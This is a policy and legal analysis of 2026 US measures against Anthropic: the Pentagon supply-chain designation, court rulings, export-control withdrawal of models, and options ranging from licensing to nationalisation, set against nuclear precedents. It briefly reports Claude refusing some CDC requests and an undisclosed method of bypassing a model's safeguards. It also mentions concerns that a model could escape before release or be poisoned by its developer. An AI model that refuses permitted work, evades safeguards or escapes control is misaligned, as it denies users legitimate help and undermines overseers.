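At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

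Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, soon after the Korean War began. The president can use it to make a company accept orders needed for national defence and fill them before other customers' orders. Wilful refusal is punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. The Act also lets the government demand information from industry. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters. Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025.

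It is unclear whether the Act could have forced Anthropic to give way. Under the regulations, a supplier can normally reject a priority order if it doesn't supply the item, or if the customer won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The government could have replied that it was ordering a product Anthropic already supplied, since the two limits existed only in the contract. Hegseth never carried out the threat, so no court had to decide.

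Lin later pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security "rather than a threat to it". An official who seriously feared that a supplier would sabotage its product would be unlikely to order more of it, although negotiators sometimes make inconsistent threats.

### The designation

Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, Trump directed every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. He accused Anthropic of trying to make the military "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if the company didn't help with the transition, with "major civil and criminal consequences to follow".

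A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell to the Pentagon, so the order, taken literally, would have cut Anthropic off from the companies whose computers it depends on.

Agencies began to obey within hours. The Treasury and the State Department stopped using Claude. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorise it, and the agency that maintains the nuclear arsenal issued stop-work orders. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them. The company estimated that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026.

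On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. No American company had received such a designation before, according to *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Mayer Brown. The laws look alike, but National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that small differences in wording decided the court cases.

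| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A 2010 provision on sensitive military systems | A 2018 law on federal technology purchases |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Effect on Anthropic | Exclusion from the Pentagon's national security systems | Removal from Pentagon systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon |
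| Court ruling | Unlawful (California, 27 August) | Lawful (Washington, 25 September) |

Neither law let Hegseth bar defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and the government's lawyers later conceded that no statute did.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one in Lin's court in San Francisco and the other directly in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to designations under the 2018 law.

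Much of the Pentagon's case before Lin rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He warned that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a battle. He also wrote that the company had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. This is the Pentagon's best evidence of a veto, because an officer who had to make that call in an emergency would depend on the company's judgement. But the call would have been to relax a limit already in the contract, and it gave Anthropic no say over other operations.

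Anthropic presented evidence that it couldn't see, change or shut down Claude once the model was running on military systems, and the government didn't rebut it. An update meant installing a whole new model, which the Pentagon and its contractors would test first. The government's lawyers then argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government, and the Fifth by giving it no chance to respond beforehand. They had also misused § 3252, which concerns covert acts by an adversary, not a supplier openly insisting on its terms. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, because the risk assessment came from Michael's office rather than from the under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March, two days after the date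 on his memorandum, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract and written "we are very close here". Lin thought this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

Anthropic did not win on every point. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude, and it left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quoted the company as saying it wanted to keep "working productively with the government", which was expected to appeal.

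The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start, refusing in April to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing "during an active military conflict". On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, which counts as manipulating the product. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt the company's "noble intentions", but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

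Katsas thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a contractor in Anthropic's position must now agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". National Law Review points out that the majority's broad definition could cover an ordinary software company that can cut off customers who don't pay.

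The two rulings can both be right about the law, because they concern different statutes, and Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about § 3252. They conflict on the facts. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech. Katsas found that it had reacted to the company's refusal of a contract term, reasoning that the Pentagon had tolerated years of public advocacy. The timing doesn't show who is right, because the public criticism and the final refusal came in the same week. But Hegseth complained in his announcement of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", which favours Lin's reading, because an official would not normally describe a technical risk in those words.

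The judges also disagreed about the technology. Lin described the two limits as purely contractual, while Katsas believed that Anthropic could enforce its contracts by training the model. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version, and that Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

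The Pentagon may currently keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but contractors may use Claude for other business. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence. They described the Pentagon's method as "conclusion first and justification later", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

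On 18 November, the government asked the D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic's request for a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the court had not decided. Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

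The dispute has not ruined Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit noted that investors reportedly valued the company at more than $900 billion after the exclusion. Lin answered that she had blocked the broadest measures since 26 March, so the company's success was weak evidence of the harm those measures would have caused. Despite the dispute, White House officials discussed collaboration on the new Mythos model with Amodei in April, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began to use it.

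### June 2026

The Anthropic lawsuits were about what the government could buy and on what terms. In June the administration turned to what developers could release to everyone else.

The US administration withdrew a draft executive order on frontier models in late May and issued a slightly modified version in June. The order sets up a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The Cairo Review says officials would test the models on classified benchmarks and keep the companies' information confidential. The order explicitly creates no licensing requirement, so on paper a developer may release a model without showing it to anyone first.

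On 9 June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw both.

Export controls restrict the sale or transfer of goods, software and technology to foreigners. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for items with both civilian and military uses, and the department can impose that requirement on a single company by letter. The department's rules can also treat giving technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export. The law was designed for shipments, but it can also stop an online service, because a company with millions of users can't easily verify each user's nationality. An order to keep a model from foreigners may leave the company little choice but to withdraw the model from Americans too.

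Anthropic said the government believed it had learned of "a method of bypassing" Fable 5's safeguards, but that officials had given no evidence or details. The company argued that the problem was limited and didn't justify such broad restrictions. Amazon Web Services, whose data centres host Anthropic's models, had reportedly alerted officials. The models became available again on 1 July, after 19 days. There is too little outside evidence to show whether the danger was serious. A short suspension while engineers fix a flaw is an ordinary safety measure, but the regulator normally says what the flaw is.

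Export controls also give a company less protection than the purchasing laws do. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export law from the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts strike down arbitrary agency decisions and on which Lin partly relied. A developer could still argue that an export order violated the Constitution, but it usually could not ask a judge to decide whether the government's reasons were sound.

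OpenAI restricted the first release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. The company had good reason to agree if it had seen its main rival lose two products by government order. In October 2026, the legal publication Lawfare called the result a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System" in the title of an analysis, despite the order's disclaimer. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe the government expects early access to advanced models and continuous consultation about major launches.

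Lawfare's phrase describes the framework's effect better than its form. A company that needs a licence can usually read the requirements, apply, and appeal if the agency refuses. AI developers have a voluntary framework, with an unwritten risk of punishment if they ignore it. That may suit a company with good contacts in Washington, but it leaves a newcomer unsure what the government expects. Outsiders can't tell how the framework operates either. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Earlier in the year, the Commerce Department published a page announcing that xAI, Google and Microsoft had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in voluntary government testing, then quickly took it down.

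### How Beijing controls its developers

The Chinese government has far more power over private companies than the US government does, but it hasn't nationalised its leading AI developers. Since August 2023, many companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator. The rules also require AI-generated content to uphold "core socialist values".

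The Cairo Review calls Beijing's approach "state steering". Officials can influence a company through the Communist Party, cybersecurity reviews, government purchases, partnerships with state-owned firms and access to computing power. They can also give informal "administrative guidance", which is risky to ignore. The state has less need to own AI developers because it can influence them in these ways.

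Beijing also has practical reasons for restraint. Chinese developers depend on talented engineers, commercial customers and open research networks, and a takeover could drive away the best people or slow the work, leaving the government with worse models. China's policy documents therefore stress pay, mobility between firms and research institutes, and support for private business. A 2025 law reaffirmed that private companies are an important part of the economy. The state still keeps final authority over military AI.

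Washington's request to OpenAI looks like administrative guidance, since the company complied without a published order. The main difference is that an American company has more recourse if it refuses. Anthropic could publish its objections, sue the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and win in one of two courts. A Chinese developer that received an ultimatum like Hegseth's from its own government would have little hope of doing any of these things.

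### Comparison with the nuclear cases

In the nuclear cases, officials relied mostly on permission, secrecy and contracts. Governments have used versions of all three on AI developers, but with a much weaker legal basis.

The need for government permission has delayed AI developers less than it delayed the companies whose centrifuge research the Atomic Energy Commission stopped for years. Under the June order on AI, the government asks for no more than 30 days, and Anthropic's models were withdrawn for less than three weeks. But the government intervened after Anthropic had launched its models, whereas an enrichment company learns the licence conditions before it builds anything.

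Secrecy is the biggest gap. No American law treats an AI discovery as secret from the moment someone makes it, as the rules on Restricted Data do for nuclear weapons. Export controls are the nearest equivalent, and an order to withhold a model from foreigners resembles the AEC's secrecy rules for KMS Fusion. However, export controls generally don't apply to technology or software that a company has published, so they are a poor way to control open-weight models. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they announced that they were withholding the methods themselves.

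Contracts had given nuclear companies a reason to accept the government's conditions, but the government penalized Anthropic by excluding it from contracts. The government did not punish DuPont for giving up the running of Hanford. Amodei had similarly offered, repeatedly, to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, though the government did not own Claude as it had owned the Hanford reactors.

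The US government has not seized any AI company, just as it did not seize any of the nuclear firms. It came closest when it threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to provide a service, but even then it would not have taken the company's shares or model weights.

The courts have played a larger part than they did in the nuclear cases. Officials needed a judge's order to stop *The Progressive*, but they acted against Anthropic without one, leaving the company to seek relief in court. Lin's preliminary order came 27 days after Trump's announcement, when several agencies had already stopped using Claude.

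The February and June measures also had different purposes. In June the government feared that other people would misuse a dangerous product, the same fear that led it to restrict centrifuges and laser enrichment. In February it objected to a company withholding a product from the military. None of the American nuclear firms was punished for withholding a product, so the February dispute is the better test of Ben Thompson's forecast that a state will make such a company submit or destroy it. So far, Anthropic has kept both of its limits and remains independent, but it has lost its place in the Pentagon's supply chain.

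## What forms could stronger state control take?

The American measures of 2026 left Anthropic's owners, staff and research in place. Stronger control could range from a licensing law to government ownership or closure of the company. The Cairo Review treats seizure as an extreme option. It argues that the important questions are who has custody of a model, who approves its release and who makes the final decision on its use. A government could give itself all three powers without buying shares in the company.

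### A power to block releases

The lightest option is a law that makes developers test their models and lets the government block dangerous ones. Congress hasn't passed such a law, but it already requires approval for aircraft and medicines. The nuclear precedent is the reactor licence, which a company needs both to build a reactor and to run it.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published with Amodei's June essay, proposes rules for developers that use more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would test for the four risks Amodei lists, publish a risk report every six months and let an independent evaluator read the unredacted version. If the tests showed a significant risk of catastrophe, an agency could seek fines, a ban on further releases or, in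 extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

This is weaker than a reactor licence, because a developer would not have to wait for approval. Anthropic also suggests ways to restrain the agency, such as requiring it to sue for every remedy, or letting it act only on a fixed list of violations and not on its own view of the danger. OpenAI had published a milder plan eight days earlier. The evaluator in that plan could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

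In October Politico published details of a bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that no other agency or official could suspend a model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in having a judge decide, because it had lost two models for 19 days in June without a court hearing.

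Safety advocates criticized the draft. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer but not the harm to the public from leaving a dangerous model available, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026). Critics preferred the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says it would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Russian article *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, complained instead that Anthropic's threshold would cover start-ups.

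Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI made the best case for the weaker power, in comments quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock thought the FRONTIER Act was stronger overall, but noted that emergency shutdown is among the easiest powers for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. The events of February had already given grounds for this worry. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, still favoured a role for the judge but conceded that it was probably time to revisit the threshold of 50 deaths.

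Cimino also had to defend the bill's override of some state laws. He cited the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, in a reply that Zvi reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Under that Act, only the federal government regulates radiation safety. But in 1984 the Supreme Court allowed the estate of Karen Silkwood, a worker contaminated with plutonium, to claim damages under state law from the company that ran the plant.

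A licensing law would most likely fail because the regulator could not judge what it was regulating. The US government's testing centre for AI had a budget of $10 million in June, less than the pay of a senior researcher at a top laboratory, according to Ferguson (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has had around $900 million a year and recovers most of that in fees from the companies it regulates. Industry could also help supervise itself. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, Ferguson notes, every American nuclear utility joined the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects its members' plants. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed a comparable body with the AI industry, according to King & Spalding's *from voluntary engagement to mandatory access*.

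A check at release may also come too late, because a model can escape or help to build its successor before the company releases it. On 30 November Anthropic delayed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen protections against unauthorised hacking. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company also urged the federal government to provide for pauses in training. A rule on training would be closer to the nuclear practice of requiring permission before construction.

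The politics of AI have changed quickly. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the strictest state AI bills had failed up to June, while modest ones had become law. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) think it is still unclear what Congress will do with this mandate.

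### Clearances and secret research

A licensed model can still be stolen, so the next step is to regulate the company's security. The state could set standards for storing weights, send its own teams to try to break in, and vet everyone with access. Anthropic's framework includes a duty to run and test a security programme, but it doesn't propose government clearances for staff. The government can demand clearances only from companies that do classified work. Congress could extend the requirement, as it has in the nuclear industry. Private employees who work unescorted at a commercial reactor must pass a background check, a psychological assessment and drug tests.

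If the vetting fails, it will most likely be because it drives away the researchers it is meant to protect. A full American security clearance normally requires citizenship. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022 more of the leading AI researchers at American institutions had come from China than from the United States. KMS Fusion had about 40 scientists when it faced this kind of restriction, but an AI developer would have to apply it to thousands of people while competing for talent. If the rule applied to the whole industry, many researchers could find equivalent work only abroad.

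Government access creates risks too. A Senate bill, the Secure AI Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to their frontier models. The agency is good at keeping secrets, but each organisation that holds a powerful model is another place from which someone could steal it.

The government could go further by classifying the research itself. To cover discoveries that companies make with their own money, Congress would need to create an AI counterpart to Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear information that is "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it is created.

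The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 already lets the US government keep some private inventions secret. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who breaks it can lose the patent rights and face up to two years in prison. The inventor can claim compensation for damage caused by the order and for the government's use of the invention. In recent years, more than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time.

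In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order for a data encryption device he had invented without access to government secrets. He protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order within months.

The Act would be a poor tool for controlling AI because it applies only to inventions for which someone seeks a patent. Developers can avoid it by keeping model weights and training methods as trade secrets, as companies already do. A broader law would face constitutional objections like those in the *Progressive* case. It would probably also fail in practice, as secrecy did in that case, because many researchers at several companies and in several countries know how to build similar models. Secrecy might delay the spread of a particular technique, but it would also hide the technique from academics and rival firms who might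 find its dangers.

### Soft nationalisation

Licences, clearances and secrecy rules can together give a state control of a company without changing who owns it. Writers on AI policy call this soft nationalisation. It has no single legal basis because it comes from contracts, security reviews, purchases, export rules and occasional new statutes.

An article in the Cairo Review predicts that stronger state control will come in stages. The government first demands information, such as test results and incident reports. It then requires companies to get its consent for certain training runs or releases. In the third stage, companies run classified projects, give the government priority access to their computers and come to depend on defence contracts. In the article's view, the United States has begun this process, and four events could speed it up: a model with clearly dangerous abilities,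 a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a breakthrough in China.

The state could also take shares in AI firms. In 2025 the US government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9 per cent of the chip-maker Intel, without a seat on the board. Trump told Time "I might" when asked whether he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. OpenAI had reportedly discussed offering the government 5 per cent. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. At that valuation, a 5 per cent stake would be worth about $62 billion.

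A government with a small stake in a company may have no control over it, or may be able to veto major decisions. When the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel in 2025, the US government obtained a single "golden share" that lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in an AI developer could let the government veto the release of model weights or the sale of the company to a foreign buyer.

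A government could own part of an AI company. The nuclear precedent is the modern enrichment industry, whose companies are private but closely tied to the state. The most likely problem is a conflict of interest, which the Atomic Energy Commission also faced. It both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics charged that the promotion weakened the regulation. Congress separated the two roles in 1974. A government that owned part of OpenAI could reduce the value of its own shares by blocking a release, and it would have a reason to treat OpenAI's competitors harshly.

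### A government laboratory

The state could instead build its own data centres, own the models trained there and hire a company or university to run the laboratory. Congress would only have to provide the money, since the government already has the contracting powers. Nobody would lose property, so this would avoid the constitutional problems of a seizure. Contractors have run the Los Alamos weapons laboratory on these terms since the Manhattan Project, and they run all but one of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories.

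The main difficulties with a secret government laboratory are cost and speed. Anthropic alone has nearly $900 billion in computing commitments, according to *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). The Department of Energy spends about $50 billion a year in total, including on nuclear weapons. A secret laboratory would have few customers to share the cost, so it would probably fall behind unless Congress gave it far more money than any existing laboratory receives.

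A government laboratory that kept up with private firms would give the state a capable model that no supplier could withhold. But the state would still have private rivals, because Anthropic and OpenAI could carry on as before.

### Taking over a company

Full nationalisation would transfer a company, or its models and equipment, to the state. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, demands this, arguing that oligarchs shouldn't control a weapon of mass destruction. A draft bill by US Senator Marsha Blackburn refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, though the Cairo Review reads this as contingency planning.

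A president who acted without Congress would face a Supreme Court ruling from the Korean War. In April 1952, President Truman feared that a looming steelworkers' strike would cause a shortage of weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and on 2 June the court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

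Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the president's power to seize the mills had to come from a statute or the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Two statutes allowed seizures, but the government admitted that it hadn't met their conditions. Congress had also refused, in 1947, to give the president a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. Truman returned the mills, and the workers struck for more than seven weeks.

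Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. He wrote that a president's authority is greatest when Congress has approved an action and weakest when Congress has opposed it. Where Congress has said nothing, there is a "zone of twilight" in which the outcome may depend on events. Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden the seizure of an AI developer, so a president would probably claim to be in this zone and point to an emergency. The company would reply that Congress has legislated on seizures in general and chosen to keep them narrow. In 1953, for example, Congress let the Defense Production Act's power to requisition property lapse. A 1948 law still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but it refers to "articles or materials", a phrase that fits an AI service awkwardly.

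The steel ruling might protect an AI company less well than it protected the mill owners. Sawyer held the mills for most of eight weeks before he lost, then returned them. If officials held an AI company's computers for that long, they could copy its models' weights. A court could order the officials to delete the copies, but the company would struggle to confirm that they had done so.

If Congress authorised a takeover, the Fifth Amendment would still require "just compensation" for private property taken for public use. Such a taking is called eminent domain. Governments mostly use it to acquire land, but Porcaro (2026) points out in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that it extends to patents, copyrights and company shares. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can also be property under the clause, so it would probably cover model weights.

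Courts normally award the fair market value, which is what a willing buyer would have paid a willing seller on the day of the taking. This is based on the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, so a government that thought a model could win a war would owe no more for it than an ordinary buyer would pay. If the government took only a copy of the weights and kept that copy secret, it might owe much less than the price of the company, since the company could go on selling its services.

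Nuclear history offers little precedent for a purchase on this scale, because Congress had few private owners to compensate in 1946.

### What Anthropic would cost

Anthropic's recent share sale makes it possible to estimate the compensation. Anthropic (2026) sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in November, raising about $93.5 billion. By 3 December the price had reached a record $122.18, which valued the company at roughly $1.63 trillion, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Dividing the value by the price gives about 13.3 billion shares. Counting options and shares promised to employees raises the total to around 18.5 billion, judging by the two valuations the Paypers gives for the first day of trading.

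The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945, or about $36 billion at today's consumer prices.

| Basis of the estimate | Cost | In Manhattan Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Existing shares at the 25 November low of $73.85 | about $985 billion | 27 |
| Existing shares at $122.18 on 3 December | about $1.63 trillion | 45 |
| Existing and promised shares at $122.18 | about $2.3 trillion | 63 |

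The price depends heavily on the date. Between 25 November and 3 December, the cost of the existing shares rose by about $645 billion, nearly 18 times the cost of the Manhattan Project. Courts generally disregard changes in value caused by the government's own project, so officials probably wouldn't pay less by announcing a plan and waiting for the shares to fall before buying. Shareholders could argue for more than the market price, since buyers of whole companies usually pay a premium.

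The $2 billion that General Groves spent on the Manhattan Project paid for factories, wages and uranium, and at the end the government had working bombs. Buying Anthropic would be different, because its share price reflects the profits that investors expect from decades of sales to businesses and the public. A government that bought the company and turned it into a defence laboratory would pay for those profits and then give most of them up. It would also have to honour the company's computing commitments or compensate the suppliers if it broke them.

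Anthropic's most valuable asset, its employees, might leave after a government takeover. The government can't compel them to stay, and California law voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. The share sale also made thousands of them millionaires on paper, so many could afford to resign. If half of the company's value depended on its researchers and they left a month after the takeover, the government would have paid about $815 billion for value it had since lost. It could not recover the money, because courts set compensation by the value on the day of the taking.

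Copies of the model weights would also reduce the value of the purchase. Amazon's data centres run Anthropic's models, so the government would need Amazon's cooperation to secure every lawful copy. If a foreign intelligence service had already stolen a copy unnoticed, the share price would not reflect the theft, and the government would pay full price as though the technology were still exclusive.

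Porcaro suggests a much cheaper method, which is to seize only the shares that control the company. Anthropic separates control from economic value. An independent trust holds a Class T share, which lets it appoint most of the board, and a company for the founders holds a Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes. Neither share carries any claim on the profits, so Porcaro argues that the government could pay far less for them than Anthropic's full value, perhaps a sum it could afford. He concedes that the approach would be novel, that judges might be sceptical and that engineers might leave. Even a successful seizure would probably lower the value of the ordinary shares, which are a large part of employees' pay, and so give staff another reason to leave.

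### Closing a company down

A state could shut down a private rival if it fears the firm more than it wants the firm's product. Congress could outlaw the firm's activity or give an official the power to stop it. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on developing "superintelligence". Another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to suspend or shut down their own systems, which would at least make an order to stop easier to carry out.

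Closing a company might cost the government less than buying it. In 1942 the War Production Board ordered American gold mines to close so that miners and equipment could go to more useful work. The owners sought compensation, but the Supreme Court refused it in 1958, partly because the government had never taken possession of the mines. If judges followed that ruling, the government could close a trillion-dollar company without compensating its owners. But the gold-mine order was temporary, and a court might treat a permanent closure differently. Porcaro thinks minority shareholders would have an easier case if the government took control of a company and shut it down than if it kept the business running.

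The nearest nuclear precedent is the Atomic Energy Commission's ban on private centrifuge research in the 1960s. There is no sign that the commission compensated anyone. More recently, Congress passed a law in 2024 ordering TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025 because of the risk that China would collect Americans' data. Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement, and the popular app stayed available. Anthropic isn't foreign-owned, so the same legal argument wouldn't work against it, but its customers would object just as strongly.

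If a state closed an AI company, the most likely failure is that the capability would still exist elsewhere. Former employees could join another developer or move abroad, and Chinese companies could continue to publish models a few months behind the best American ones.

### An international owner

Some people would prefer that no single state hold such a technology, and American officials seriously considered this in 1946. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous nuclear plant. National governments and companies could do only the safer work, under licence. The committee reasoned that inspectors alone could not reliably catch a state diverting material from its own plants. If no one but the authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, finding one run by anyone else would prove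 a violation.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to present the plan to the United Nations, added penalties that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned and existing bombs destroyed before any system of control was set up. It was also secretly building its own bomb. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could go no further without Soviet consent.

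The Soviet Union objected to the Baruch Plan because the plan would have required it to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own programme while the United States kept its weapons throughout the transition. Daalder instead says the plan failed because it asked the one country with the bomb to surrender its advantage on a promise that everyone else would do the same, but the United States had itself offered that surrender. An international owner of AI would face the same dispute over who gives up what first. China would have little reason to halt its developers while American companies kept their lead, and the United States would not give up that lead before it could check what China was doing.

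Daalder himself proposes that Anthropic's owners sell the company and its intellectual property to the European Union, which he regards as more committed to regulation and safety. This would avoid negotiation with China. He admits the idea sounds outlandish. He presented it as an alternative to selling shares to the public, which Anthropic had not yet done at the time.

At the 3 December price, the purchase would cost about seven times the EU's annual budget of roughly €200 billion, and the member states would have to borrow most of the money jointly. The founders and the trust would have to agree to the sale. The US government would have to agree too, because the president can block a foreign purchase of an American company on national security grounds. The administration stopped foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models in June, so it would be very unlikely to let them buy the company.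 Even if the sale went through, most of Anthropic's staff and computers would be in the United States, where export controls would still apply to them. The proposal is more realistic as a description of the kind of owner Daalder wants than as a plan to buy the company.

### What rival states might do

Any of the heavier options would also change how other countries saw American AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argues that great powers would threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI that could dominate the world. The sabotage would start with covert interference and escalate to open attacks on data centres if necessary. If every power knows this, each has a reason not to make such a bid. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM.

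"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the risk of sabotage by rival states is a reason not to launch a Manhattan Project for AI. The original project was secret, and no rival could reach it. A modern version would need enormous data centres that satellites could photograph, and if the US government announced that it had merged the leading developers, Beijing would conclude that the race had entered its final stage. Nationalisation could therefore provoke an attack that its supporters hoped it would make the country strong enough to survive. It might also make the attack easier by gathering the best researchers and computers at fewer sites.

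The main criticism of MAIM is that nobody can identify when a rival should act. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and each side knows roughly how the other would respond. Analysts at RAND and elsewhere have objected that AI progress, by contrast, is gradual and partly invisible, so a state might strike a harmless project or miss a decisive one. Sabotage might also gain only a few months if the other side kept copies of its models and its researchers survived. Because the threat would work only sometimes and neither side can measure the danger, it could make a crisis more likely.

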